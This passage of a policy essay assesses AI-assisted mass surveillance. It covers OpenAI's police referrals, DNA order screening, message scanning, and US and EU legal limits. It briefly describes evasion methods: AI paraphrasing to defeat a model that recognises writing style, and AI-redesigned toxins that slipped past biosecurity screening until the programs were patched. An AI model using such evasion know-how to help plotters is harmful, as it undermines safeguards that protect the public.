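Even less is known about how many cases OpenAI misses. Suppose ChatGPT had 500 million users and they committed murder at roughly the world average of 5 per 100,000 people a year. They would kill about 6,250 people a quarter, though ChatGPT's users may be less violent than average. Even if every one of the 200 referrals had stopped a killing, that would be about 3 per cent of the total. This shows how many attacks could happen without being reflected in the number of referrals. It doesn't estimate how many confessions OpenAI overlooks, since many killings are unplanned and most killers presumably never mention them to a chatbot.

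OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes it as a report on violence prevention, and according to Bot Mutiny it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would be the outcomes of all referrals, including the embarrassing ones. OpenAI could also have outside experts read a random sample of conversations that its software did not flag. Even a large sample might contain no real plots, but it would probably contain some threats, which the experts could use to estimate what share of threats the software misses.

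### Can the reviewers keep up?

A person reviews every referral, and few people do this work. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* refers to "a small team" that reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" facing millions of messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

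As a rough estimate, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation, seven hours a day, can review about 1,700 a month. If the software flags 100,000 conversations a month, the company needs about 60 reviewers just to give each one a first look. Five minutes is not long to decide whether a stranger is serious, and the reviewer is supposed to consider the user's earlier behaviour too.

If reviewers have a backlog, they may read a correct flag too late to act on it. The man in Florida had set himself an end-of-month deadline, so a flag that waited five weeks for review would have been useless. Hiring more reviewers would help, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford them. The company could also let AI do more of the sorting than it already does, but then nobody would read the conversations that the AI wrongly ranked lowest.

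In Bostrom's proposal, software would do nearly all the watching, and people would see only what it passes on. OpenAI already monitors ChatGPT users this way, though it covers only text and a fraction of humanity, and its human reviewers are reportedly overwhelmed.

### Have companies caught anything more ambitious?

All these cases involve one person threatening people with ordinary weapons. AI companies also look for hackers, propagandists and people working on dangerous biology, and they publish some of what they find. The activities in these reports are closer to the individual misuse that worries Bostrom, but they had often already begun.

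OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a typical case. OpenAI investigated social media posts written with AI, which led it to a supposed institute based in Israel, whose website had copied academic work and an index that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts after the campaign had started publishing, though the campaign seems to have reached few people. Bot Mutiny reports that an Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under false names before OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts involved.

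In cyberattacks, too, detection can come after the first damage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The group had broken into a few of them before Anthropic cut off its access.

Stopping such campaigns partway through is worthwhile, because a propagandist or hacker has to keep working to do more damage. Each additional day also gives the company more activity to notice. But if a pathogen needs only one release, the company has to detect the person while they are still planning or experimenting.

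The five biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are more relevant here because they involved research rather than an attack. Finding such research is an achievement for a monitoring system, even if a transcript doesn't always show what the research is for.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they can't publish the ones they never noticed. Their reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but almost no evidence of what share it catches. The reports also leave out people using models that no company oversees.

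### Should companies report more people?

At the meeting the Wall Street Journal described, some OpenAI employees wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) points out that AI companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, so they have largely decided for themselves whether to report it.

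One reason for a lower threshold is that people planning violence don't always disclose their full plans. A rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date will miss anyone who leaves one out. Another reason is that an unnecessary police inquiry is usually much less harmful than a school shooting.

I think a better reason is that the police can check things the company can't. Suppose one in 1,000 of the users whom OpenAI bans for violent conversations will go on to attack someone. That is far too few to justify visiting them all. But suppose one type of police record, such as a recent call about a dangerous incident at home, is 50 times as common among future attackers as among other banned users. A banned user with such a record has about a 5 per cent chance of being a future attacker. That doesn't justify an arrest, but it's a very good reason to find out whether there are guns in the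 house. An officer who had both the conversations and the report of the fire might have seen Tumbler Ridge as a case like this.

This only works if the police check quietly before they act. If they send armed officers in response to every referral, a lower threshold means many more frightening visits to people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. Some of those people will be mentally ill, and a visit could turn violent. Referring too many cases would also move OpenAI's backlog to the police, who would struggle to find the urgent ones.

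The other serious objection is that people in distress may stop confiding in chatbots if they expect their words to reach the police. Many users tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and it might talk some of them out of violence or steer them towards treatment. If they say nothing, the company can neither help them nor detect them. If half of would-be attackers stopped confiding in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to detect twice the share of the rest to catch as many as before.

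Nobody knows how large this effect is, but OpenAI has given users other reasons to be wary. Cox (2026) found in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people also read users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. That work is separate from the safety reviews, but a user deciding whether to confess something frightening may not care much about the difference.

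OpenAI is also adding responses milder than contacting the police, a little like the first steps open to Bostrom's freedom officers. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may suspend the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures do less harm than a police report when the company is wrong, so it can use them on weaker evidence.

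These measures can still fail. Ending the conversation, like a ban, removes the chance to change the person's mind. Warnings to parents may not arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers an October report that found the equivalent alerts for suicidal teenagers had not reached parents.

On balance, OpenAI was right to loosen a rule that let it discuss a user's violent fantasies for days and then tell nobody. How far it should loosen the rule depends mostly on what happened to the 200 people it reported. The company could ask the police forces that received its tips what happened, and it should publish their answers before it lowers the threshold for reporting again.

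## Does detection keep pace with evasion?

The people OpenAI reported to the police had typed their plans into a service that keeps records and employs people to review them. Plotters who expect surveillance will try to avoid it, and the AI that helps agencies interpret records can also help plotters leave fewer of them.

### What advantages does each side have?

A surveillance agency can keep records and search them later. A purchase that seemed unimportant in March may look important in September, once investigators have learned how a new kind of plot works. Cheap AI analysis makes old records more useful, for as long as the agency keeps them. But the search has to happen while somebody can still stop the plot. Once a pathogen is spreading, investigators can use old records for little more than identifying the culprit.

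A plotter also has to hide every revealing step, because watchers need to spot only one. And watchers may have stronger AI, because developers test their best models privately before the public can use them.

Plotters can wait for better tools or for a time when the police are busy, so agencies have to be ready every day. Plotters can also learn from other people's failures, since trials and news reports often explain how the police found someone. Agencies learn mostly from the plots they detect, and they learn nothing from a well-hidden plot until the attack.

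Plotters can also imitate ordinary behaviour or use tools that nobody monitors. AI makes imitation easier. For example, a reader commenting on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* points out that a language model can paraphrase a person's writing in the model's own style, which would hide habits that another model might recognise.

### How much do repeated chances help?

Suppose a plan takes ten steps, such as buying equipment and asking for advice, and a monitoring system has a 30 per cent chance of detecting each one. If the detections are independent, the probability that the system misses all ten steps is 0.7^10, or about 2.8 per cent, so it catches about 97 per cent of such plans.

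Now suppose that 10 per cent of plotters can hide every step, perhaps because they do all their work somewhere without sensors. The system still catches 97 per cent of the others, but the share it catches overall falls to about 87 per cent. More than four times as many plots get through as before, and about four-fifths of those are by plotters the system had no chance of catching.

The table shows what happens if the sensors improve.

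| Chance of detecting each step | Plots caught if nobody can hide every step | If 5% of plotters can | If 10% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% |

If 10 per cent of plotters are hidden at every step, perfect sensors would raise the share detected only from 87 to 90 per cent. Halving the hidden group would raise it to 92 per cent with the existing sensors. A blind spot that covers every step matters more than sensor quality, so an agency should usually look for conduct it can't observe before upgrading the cameras it has.

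This requirement is extreme for the single-release pathogen. If the authorities have to stop 99.9987 per cent of attempts, they will fall short if more than about one plotter in 76,000 can hide everything, however good the sensors are.

Detection also depends on how many steps a plan has. If each step has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, the system catches 83 per cent of five-step plans and 66 per cent of three-step plans. AI could remove some of the most visible steps, such as recruiting a specialist or writing to one for advice.

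Repeated chances to flag a project also increase false alarms, because innocent projects have steps too. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent steps, it will flag about 1 per cent of innocent ten-step projects. Waiting for two flags before alerting anyone would reduce the false alarms to about one innocent project in 22,000 if the errors were independent, but the system would then catch only 85 per cent of plots, even with no hidden group. It would also catch them later, leaving the police less time to act.

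### Can a plotter use AI that nobody monitors?

The man in Florida was caught because he confided in a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers. Had he used an open-weight model on his own hardware, no company would have received the conversation. The capability he would have lost by switching depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because nobody released a better open model in the following month.

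Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so scores on public tests may overstate open models' abilities. If that is still true, three months probably understates the practical lag.

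Even ten months gives little protection against a patient plotter. Someone whose project will take a year can start with a weaker model and switch when a better one comes out. Once an open model is good enough to guide someone through making a weapon, better closed models reduce the danger only if somebody uses them for detection or defence.

Hardware is a more useful obstacle for now. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Storing them at half a byte each takes about 1.5 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has, so most people who want to use the full model will rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor them. But smaller models keep improving, so this obstacle may not last.

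Developers can also reduce dangerous abilities before they publish a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

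The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot deserves some credit for making them and publishing the comparison, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because finding flaws in software takes much of the same skill as writing it. Removing specialised knowledge about pathogens might work better, since most users would not notice the loss.

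A developer can't correct a mistake after release because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Constantin adds a warning from safety researchers that open models' safeguards lag behind those of closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

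### Should phones scan messages before encrypting them?

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message may know who wrote to whom and when, but it can't read the content. Client-side scanning avoids this problem by checking the content on the device, before encryption or after decryption. Apple announced such a scanner for photographs in 2021 and later abandoned it.

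In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers argued that such scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone while giving the police doubtful help. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises their view that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The scanner also gives attackers a new part of the phone to target, and the phone's owner cannot easily check what it searches for. A skilled plotter can study the scanner because it sits on the plotter's own phone.

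The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, said in 2025 that tools for matching known child abuse images were effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. That may be right, but a scanner looking for weapons plots would have to interpret everyone's private conversations and would make many more mistakes. It would also miss anyone who used software without a scanner.

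The European Union has been arguing over message scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse law that critics call "Chat Control". The original proposal covered encrypted messages, but in July 2026 the EU instead extended temporary rules that let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted ones. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted apps remain exempt.

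The permanent law is still under negotiation. By late November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of it, according to the anoni.net community. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal by the Irish presidency of the EU Council, which represents the member states, to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says dropping it could permit scanning on devices. The next round of talks, on 8 December, is supposed to be the last.

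The two sides also disagree about whose messages companies may scan. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wants monitoring aimed at particular users, with a judge's permission, but the Commission and the Council do not accept this. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to campaigner Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

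Even the broadest version under discussion covers child abuse, not weapons, and lets companies choose whether to scan. Universal monitoring would require far more than EU governments have been able to agree on in four years.

### Could AI break the encryption instead?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

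An agency that could exploit such a weakness might read intercepted messages without putting a scanner on anyone's phone. It might also decrypt messages it had stored years ago, which would make old records much more valuable. But the companies have not named the affected algorithms, so nobody outside a small group can tell which messages, if any, are at risk.

Any such advantage would probably be temporary. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Plotters can switch too, and many will do so automatically when their software updates. Criminals and hostile governments may also find the weaknesses while ordinary people are still exposed to them. The exposed data could include the encrypted video that Bostrom's freedom tags would upload.

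The new cryptography may have its own flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures that was not protecting any working systems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued after the HAWK result that AI could not have become good at codebreaking at a better time, because engineers are already choosing new methods and can discard the weak ones before adopting them. Green's exception is if AI undermines all of the hard mathematical problems on which encryption depends. In that case, watchers and everyone else could read nearly everything.

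### Can DNA companies recognise a disguised order?

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which builds it from a sequence the customer sends. A careful company first checks who the customer is. Its software then compares the sequence, and the proteins it would produce, with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an expert reviews the order and may ask what it is for. The company doesn't need to know anything about the customer's conversations, movements or home.

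The weakness is that this kind of software checks for similarity to sequences in a database. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into much the same shape. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so a redesigned toxin might not resemble anything in the database.

Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs were very good at recognising the original proteins but unreliable with the redesigned ones, and one flagged only about a quarter. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on a fix, after which the programs caught,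 on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one includes many redesigned proteins that would probably have done nothing. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 per cent would have been dangerous. A plotter would have to make and test the proteins, and somebody might notice. The study concerned individual proteins, which can't spread from person to person as a virus can.

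This is still the best example here of detection catching up with evasion. Well-intentioned researchers found the flaw first, and the developers could fix it because everyone could agree on what the software should have flagged. But the fix works against the design tools the researchers tried, and someone will have to repeat the testing and repairs as the tools improve.

A plotter's chance of success can also differ from a detector's 3 per cent miss rate. Someone who submits one design after another will probably trigger an alarm, especially if companies tell each other about suspicious orders. Someone who can find out privately which designs would pass has better odds. A detector is therefore most useful when evaders can't test designs against it without revealing themselves.

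The software is also useless if the order goes to a company that doesn't screen, or if the customer owns a synthesis machine. This is why Bostrom wants to keep the machines at a few closely monitored providers.

### Who gains when both sides have strong AI?

Computer security gives some idea of what happens when attackers and defenders improve together. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Defenders may have the advantage in the long run, because they can attack their own systems first and then repair each flaw for every user at once.

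A monitoring agency can also test itself by paying teams to plan mock plots. But many of the gaps it finds will be much harder to repair than those in DNA screening, which developers could make stricter without watching anyone new. If a team avoids detection by working in a garage, the agency has to put sensors in garages or accept the gap. If a team avoids it by behaving like hobbyists, the agency has to investigate more hobbyists.

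AI also changes how many people a plotter has to trust. The NSA discovered Najibullah Zazi's plan because he emailed a courier for advice about explosives. A plotter who gets the same advice from a monitored chatbot still sends a risky message, which the company may well notice, but one who uses an open-weight model on private hardware may not have to send any message.

I think strong AI favours watchers against people who use ordinary services and talk about their plans, because reading what they write used to be too expensive. It probably favours evaders when a plan needs few steps, no accomplices and no scarce materials. This resembles Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where the argument for universal monitoring is strongest.

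### Why do careless and careful plotters need separate answers?

An average detection rate can hide a large difference between plotters. Suppose again that a plan has ten steps and that the system detects 30 per cent of steps on average. Half the plotters are careless, with a 55 per cent chance of detection at each step, and half are careful, with a 5 per cent chance. The system will catch almost all of the careless plotters but only 40 per cent of the careful ones. Overall, it will catch 70 per cent of plotters, far below the 97 per cent it would catch if everyone faced the same 30 per cent chance at each step.

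The agency might not notice the problem. About seven in ten of the people it caught would be careless, while nearly everyone it missed would be careful, so judging the system by its successes would make it look much better than it was.

Careless people can still do terrible harm. The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around OpenAI's ban by opening a second account, which takes no expertise. Recognising returning users and promptly reporting serious threats to the police would be sensible improvements to the services such people already use, and neither requires cameras in every home.

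Careful plotters will avoid monitored services, so reading more ordinary conversations adds little. Authorities have a better chance of catching them at steps they can't avoid, such as buying a scarce material or ordering DNA. Informants may help if a group is involved, and vaccines or protective equipment can reduce the damage if detection fails.

Being careful also slows a project down, and a plotter who avoids all contact with other people has nobody to correct technical mistakes. Some people who could hide well will never manage to build anything. But the patience and skill needed to hide a long project also help to complete it, so the plotters a system misses may well be more dangerous than the ones it catches. AI could weaken this connection between hiding and building by giving a careless person technical skills or by reminding a skilled one to be careful.

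## Could a detected plan be stopped in time and within the law?

To stop a plan that a monitoring system has flagged, someone has to verify that it is real, decide what to do and reach the plotter before they finish. The law limits each of these steps and usually requires more evidence than an early warning provides.

### How long do the authorities have?

Suppose a system detects every plan two-thirds of the way through. If the plan is a twelve-month laboratory project, four months remain for investigators to look into the person's orders, ask a biologist what they might be for and apply for a warrant. If the plan takes three hours, as it might with "easy nukes", only one hour remains. Say a freedom officer needs 10 minutes to study the feed and 10 more to question the wearer, and the police need 35 minutes to arrive. These steps take 55 minutes, so if the flag first waits six minutes in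 a queue, the police arrive too late.

Questioning a real plotter also gives them a reason to hurry. In the slower case, it gives them a chance to destroy evidence or move the work, so investigators would usually prefer to watch quietly at first. But they can't safely watch for the whole four months, because once a usable pathogen exists, the plotter can release it at any moment, including when the police arrive. Investigators must act before the weapon first works, and they may not know when that will be.

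Software could save time by acting on its own, for example by locking a door. But then nobody would check the flag first, and every false alarm would lead to action against an innocent person. Sending the police to every flag would also be hard. Even very accurate daily screening of 300 million people could raise about 110 million false alarms a year. Americans make roughly 240 million emergency calls a year, so the flags could add nearly half that number to the police's workload, and almost none would point to a real threat.

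### What went wrong when the authorities already had a name?

Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had investigated him in 2014 and closed the case. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2023 that MI5 had received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the months before the bombing. Officers thought at the time that these might concern innocent activity or ordinary crime. One officer saw a possible threat to national security but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up the same day.

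Saunders called this a significant missed opportunity. Abedi flew back from Libya four days before the attack, and if the response had been quicker, officers might have followed him to the car where he kept the explosives. Saunders could not say that a quicker response would probably have prevented the bombing.

His inquiry also found that about 15 minutes before the explosion, a member of the public told a steward that Abedi looked suspicious. The steward took several minutes to tell a colleague, who then couldn't get through on the radio. In both cases somebody had noticed Abedi, but the warning didn't reach anyone who could stop him.

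The same thing happened before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. A caller told the FBI on 5 January that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. Staff closed the tip without sending it to the Miami field office, and 40 days later Cruz killed 17 people. A state commission found that the shooting lasted less than four minutes and that an armed deputy at the school did not go in. The FBI had weeks to visit Cruz, but once he started shooting, nobody further away than the deputy could have done much.

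AI could remove some of these delays, because software can write and forward a report in seconds. Deciding whether to report someone is harder to automate, as OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user showed. Inquiries are held after the attacker is known, whereas MI5 in 2017 had to pick Abedi out from about 3,000 active suspects and 20,000 former ones. If software had marked all of them as urgent, MI5 might have taken just as long to get to him.

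### How much certainty does each response need?

American law requires a particular level of evidence for most police responses. Courts avoid giving these levels as percentages, but federal judges did so in a survey that the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. The last column gives rough averages of their answers.

| Response | What US law generally requires | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
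| A conversation the person can refuse | No evidence | n/a |
| A brief stop in the street | Reasonable suspicion | 30% |
| An arrest, or a search of a home | Probable cause | 45% |
| Jail before a federal trial because the person is dangerous | A criminal charge, plus clear and convincing evidence of danger | 75% |
| Prison | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | 90% |

When plotters are one in a million, even a very accurate test may be right about only one in 1,000 of the people it flags. That would justify a voluntary conversation, but nothing compulsory. A second, independent test of the flagged people could raise the share to about half, which is roughly enough for an arrest. Existing legal rules therefore fit screening in stages fairly well, if there is time for the second test.

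These thresholds mostly don't depend on how serious the suspected crime is. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a gun did not justify stopping and frisking a young man, but it left open whether a tip about a bomb might need less support. It would be strange to require exactly the same evidence for a suspected pathogen as for a suspected pistol. But if the threshold falls as the feared harm grows, officials can justify almost any action by imagining a bad enough disaster.

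Some useful responses don't involve the police. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that authorities could bar people suspected on weak evidence from the equipment and materials they would need to carry out a plan. If the authorities were wrong, an innocent biologist might lose a few weeks of work, which is tolerable even when the evidence is slight.

### Should a 1 per cent risk be enough to detain someone?

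Bostrom also describes, but doesn't recommend, a much harsher policy that governments without universal monitoring might try. They would imprison anyone who, according to "some set of unreliable indicators", had a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city.

Expected deaths provide an uncomfortable argument for preventive detention. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people and one attempt in ten succeeds. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of trying then accounts for 1,000 expected deaths, and few people would say one person's liberty outweighs that. If a country had 300 plotters and detained everyone who posed the same 1 per cent risk, including all the plotters, it would hold 30,000 people, 29,700 of them innocent. By comparison, American prisons and jails already hold nearly two million people.

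However, nobody could know that the risk was 1 per cent, because attempts have been far too rare to show how often people with particular indicators go on to make one. If the true figure were one in 100,000, holding the same 300 plotters would mean detaining 30 million people, a tenth of the country.

Officials might never discover the mistake, either. Patel (2026) points out in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that when a model flags someone who never attacks, we can't tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. Detention makes this problem much worse, because a detainee has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

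The calculation also compares detention only with doing nothing, but the police could search the suspect's house instead. If a search cleared most innocent suspects, it would provide much of the safety of detention with a small fraction of the harm to innocent people. Searching a house on slight evidence would still be an intrusion, but it would be over in a day.

Due process means the fair procedures a government must follow before it takes away someone's liberty. A person accused of a past crime can produce an alibi or challenge a witness, but no one can produce an alibi for something they might do next year. If the indicators are secret, the detainee can't dispute them. There is also no obvious release date, because the detainee has no sentence to serve and can't show that the danger has passed.

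Detaining a suspected plotter is harder to justify than quarantine, though defenders could call both precautions rather than punishments. Governments do confine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, and a decent government could house and compensate detained suspects well. But an infected traveller is dangerous whatever they decide, and usually only until they recover, whereas a suspected plotter may still change their mind. The government would be locking up the suspect for a choice they haven't made. American law already resists such detention. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital just because he was dangerous, once he was no longer mentally ill.

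Most real plots wouldn't require pre-emptive detention, because attempts and conspiracies are already crimes, and Britain also has an offence of preparing terrorist acts. Police who find a half-built weapon can usually arrest its maker for crimes already committed. Pre-emptive detention adds most when the preparation looks innocent until the last few minutes, but the indicators are also least reliable in those cases.

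### Can the US government simply buy the data?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant based on probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to days or months of location records held by a phone company. On 29 June 2026, the Court extended that protection to a few hours of location data in *Chatrie v. United States*, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

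*Chatrie v. United States* began with the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which asks for information about every phone near a place at a particular time. Google eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie, according to the Supreme Court. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports that the Court held police had conducted a search, even though the records they wanted covered only a limited time and were held by Google. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was specific enough or supported by enough evidence. Lower courts will consider this first, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Their answer matters a great deal for universal monitoring, which would resemble a geofence around the whole country that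 never expired.

But federal agencies say these rulings cover only data that the government forces a company to hand over, so they buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes the contents of messages. The Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, which was one of the issues behind its dispute with Anthropic.

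In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch cites Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares government purchases of data to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant. The agencies' best reply is that anyone can buy the data, and police don't normally need a warrant to buy what is on sale to the public. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, disputes the assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. His position makes more sense after *Chatrie*, since a visit to a psychiatrist is equally private whether the government buys or demands the record.

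Congress could settle the question. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the Senate never took it up, and similar bills are pending. For now, agencies can lawfully carry out some bulk surveillance of Americans, at least by their own reading of the law.

### What happens when AI searches intercepted messages?

Section 702, the law behind the surveillance programme that helped to catch Najibullah Zazi, expired on 12 June 2026. Collection can continue because a court approved a year of it in March, and existing orders stay in force until they run out. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of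 FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

The main dispute in Congress is over the FBI's power to search, without a warrant, for Americans' messages that agencies collected because those Americans wrote to a foreign target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 2024 reforms were working and that Congress should not require a court order. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* counters that the government would have needed a warrant or court order if it had set out to eavesdrop on these Americans. In the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident, a federal judge found that some of the FBI's searches had required a warrant but let the government keep the evidence.

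Defenders of warrantless searches reasonably worry about missing unknown plotters. Investigators need evidence against someone to get a warrant, and they may be searching because they don't have any yet. Lawfare quotes a presidential advisory board's warning that requiring a warrant every time would keep agencies from discovering threats. Supporters of universal monitoring would make the same argument against needing a warrant to monitor each citizen.

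AI makes the existing rules less useful whichever side wins. An analyst looking for an American's messages normally types a name or email address, which leaves a record that overseers can check. But Patel explains that a language model can search by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model could return an American's messages even though nobody typed that person's name. The official count of searches could therefore keep falling while officials read more Americans' messages.

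Patel describes similar problems with two other protections. Intelligence reports replace Americans' names with labels, and an analyst must formally request a name to see it, but a model might identify the person from context. Agencies must also delete some data after five years unless someone marks it as potentially valuable, and analysts may mark much more if they think a model could find a use for it later.

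*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, proposes a "human observability" test for automated searches, in which the threshold question is whether people can observe the results. This sensibly avoids treating every spam filter as surveillance. But if courts applied the test to Bostrom's panopticon, software might be able to watch everyone lawfully, and constitutional limits would apply only when a freedom officer opened a feed.

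### What does the EU forbid?

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans concern police work. The first covers software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to it. They could therefore use AI to examine a suspect's chemical orders, but not to draw up a list of likely bombers from age, neighbourhood and temperament.

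The second ban covers real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live face recognition, when police use it for law enforcement. It has three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes

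Even then, a country must first pass a law allowing the use. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The police may look only for particular people. The Act doesn't cover London's face recognition cameras because Britain has left the EU.

The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs it. So under the Act, a police force could not scan every face in a city to look for unknown plotters, but an intelligence service could, unless national constitutions or human rights law prevented it. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds a similar gap in Britain, which exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules on AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration replaced the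 Biden administration's framework for AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties, but Just Security criticizes it for not explaining how agencies should ensure this.

### What would these rules have to become?

Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before searching their home. Universal monitoring would search everyone to find out whom to suspect. American courts could permit this by deciding that observation by a machine is not a search, or by creating a very large exception for catastrophic threats. The Supreme Court has hinted at a small exception. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down roadblocks meant to catch drug offenders, but said the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitably tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Such a roadblock would be temporary, whereas Bostrom's system would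 have to run permanently because someone might start a new plot at any time.

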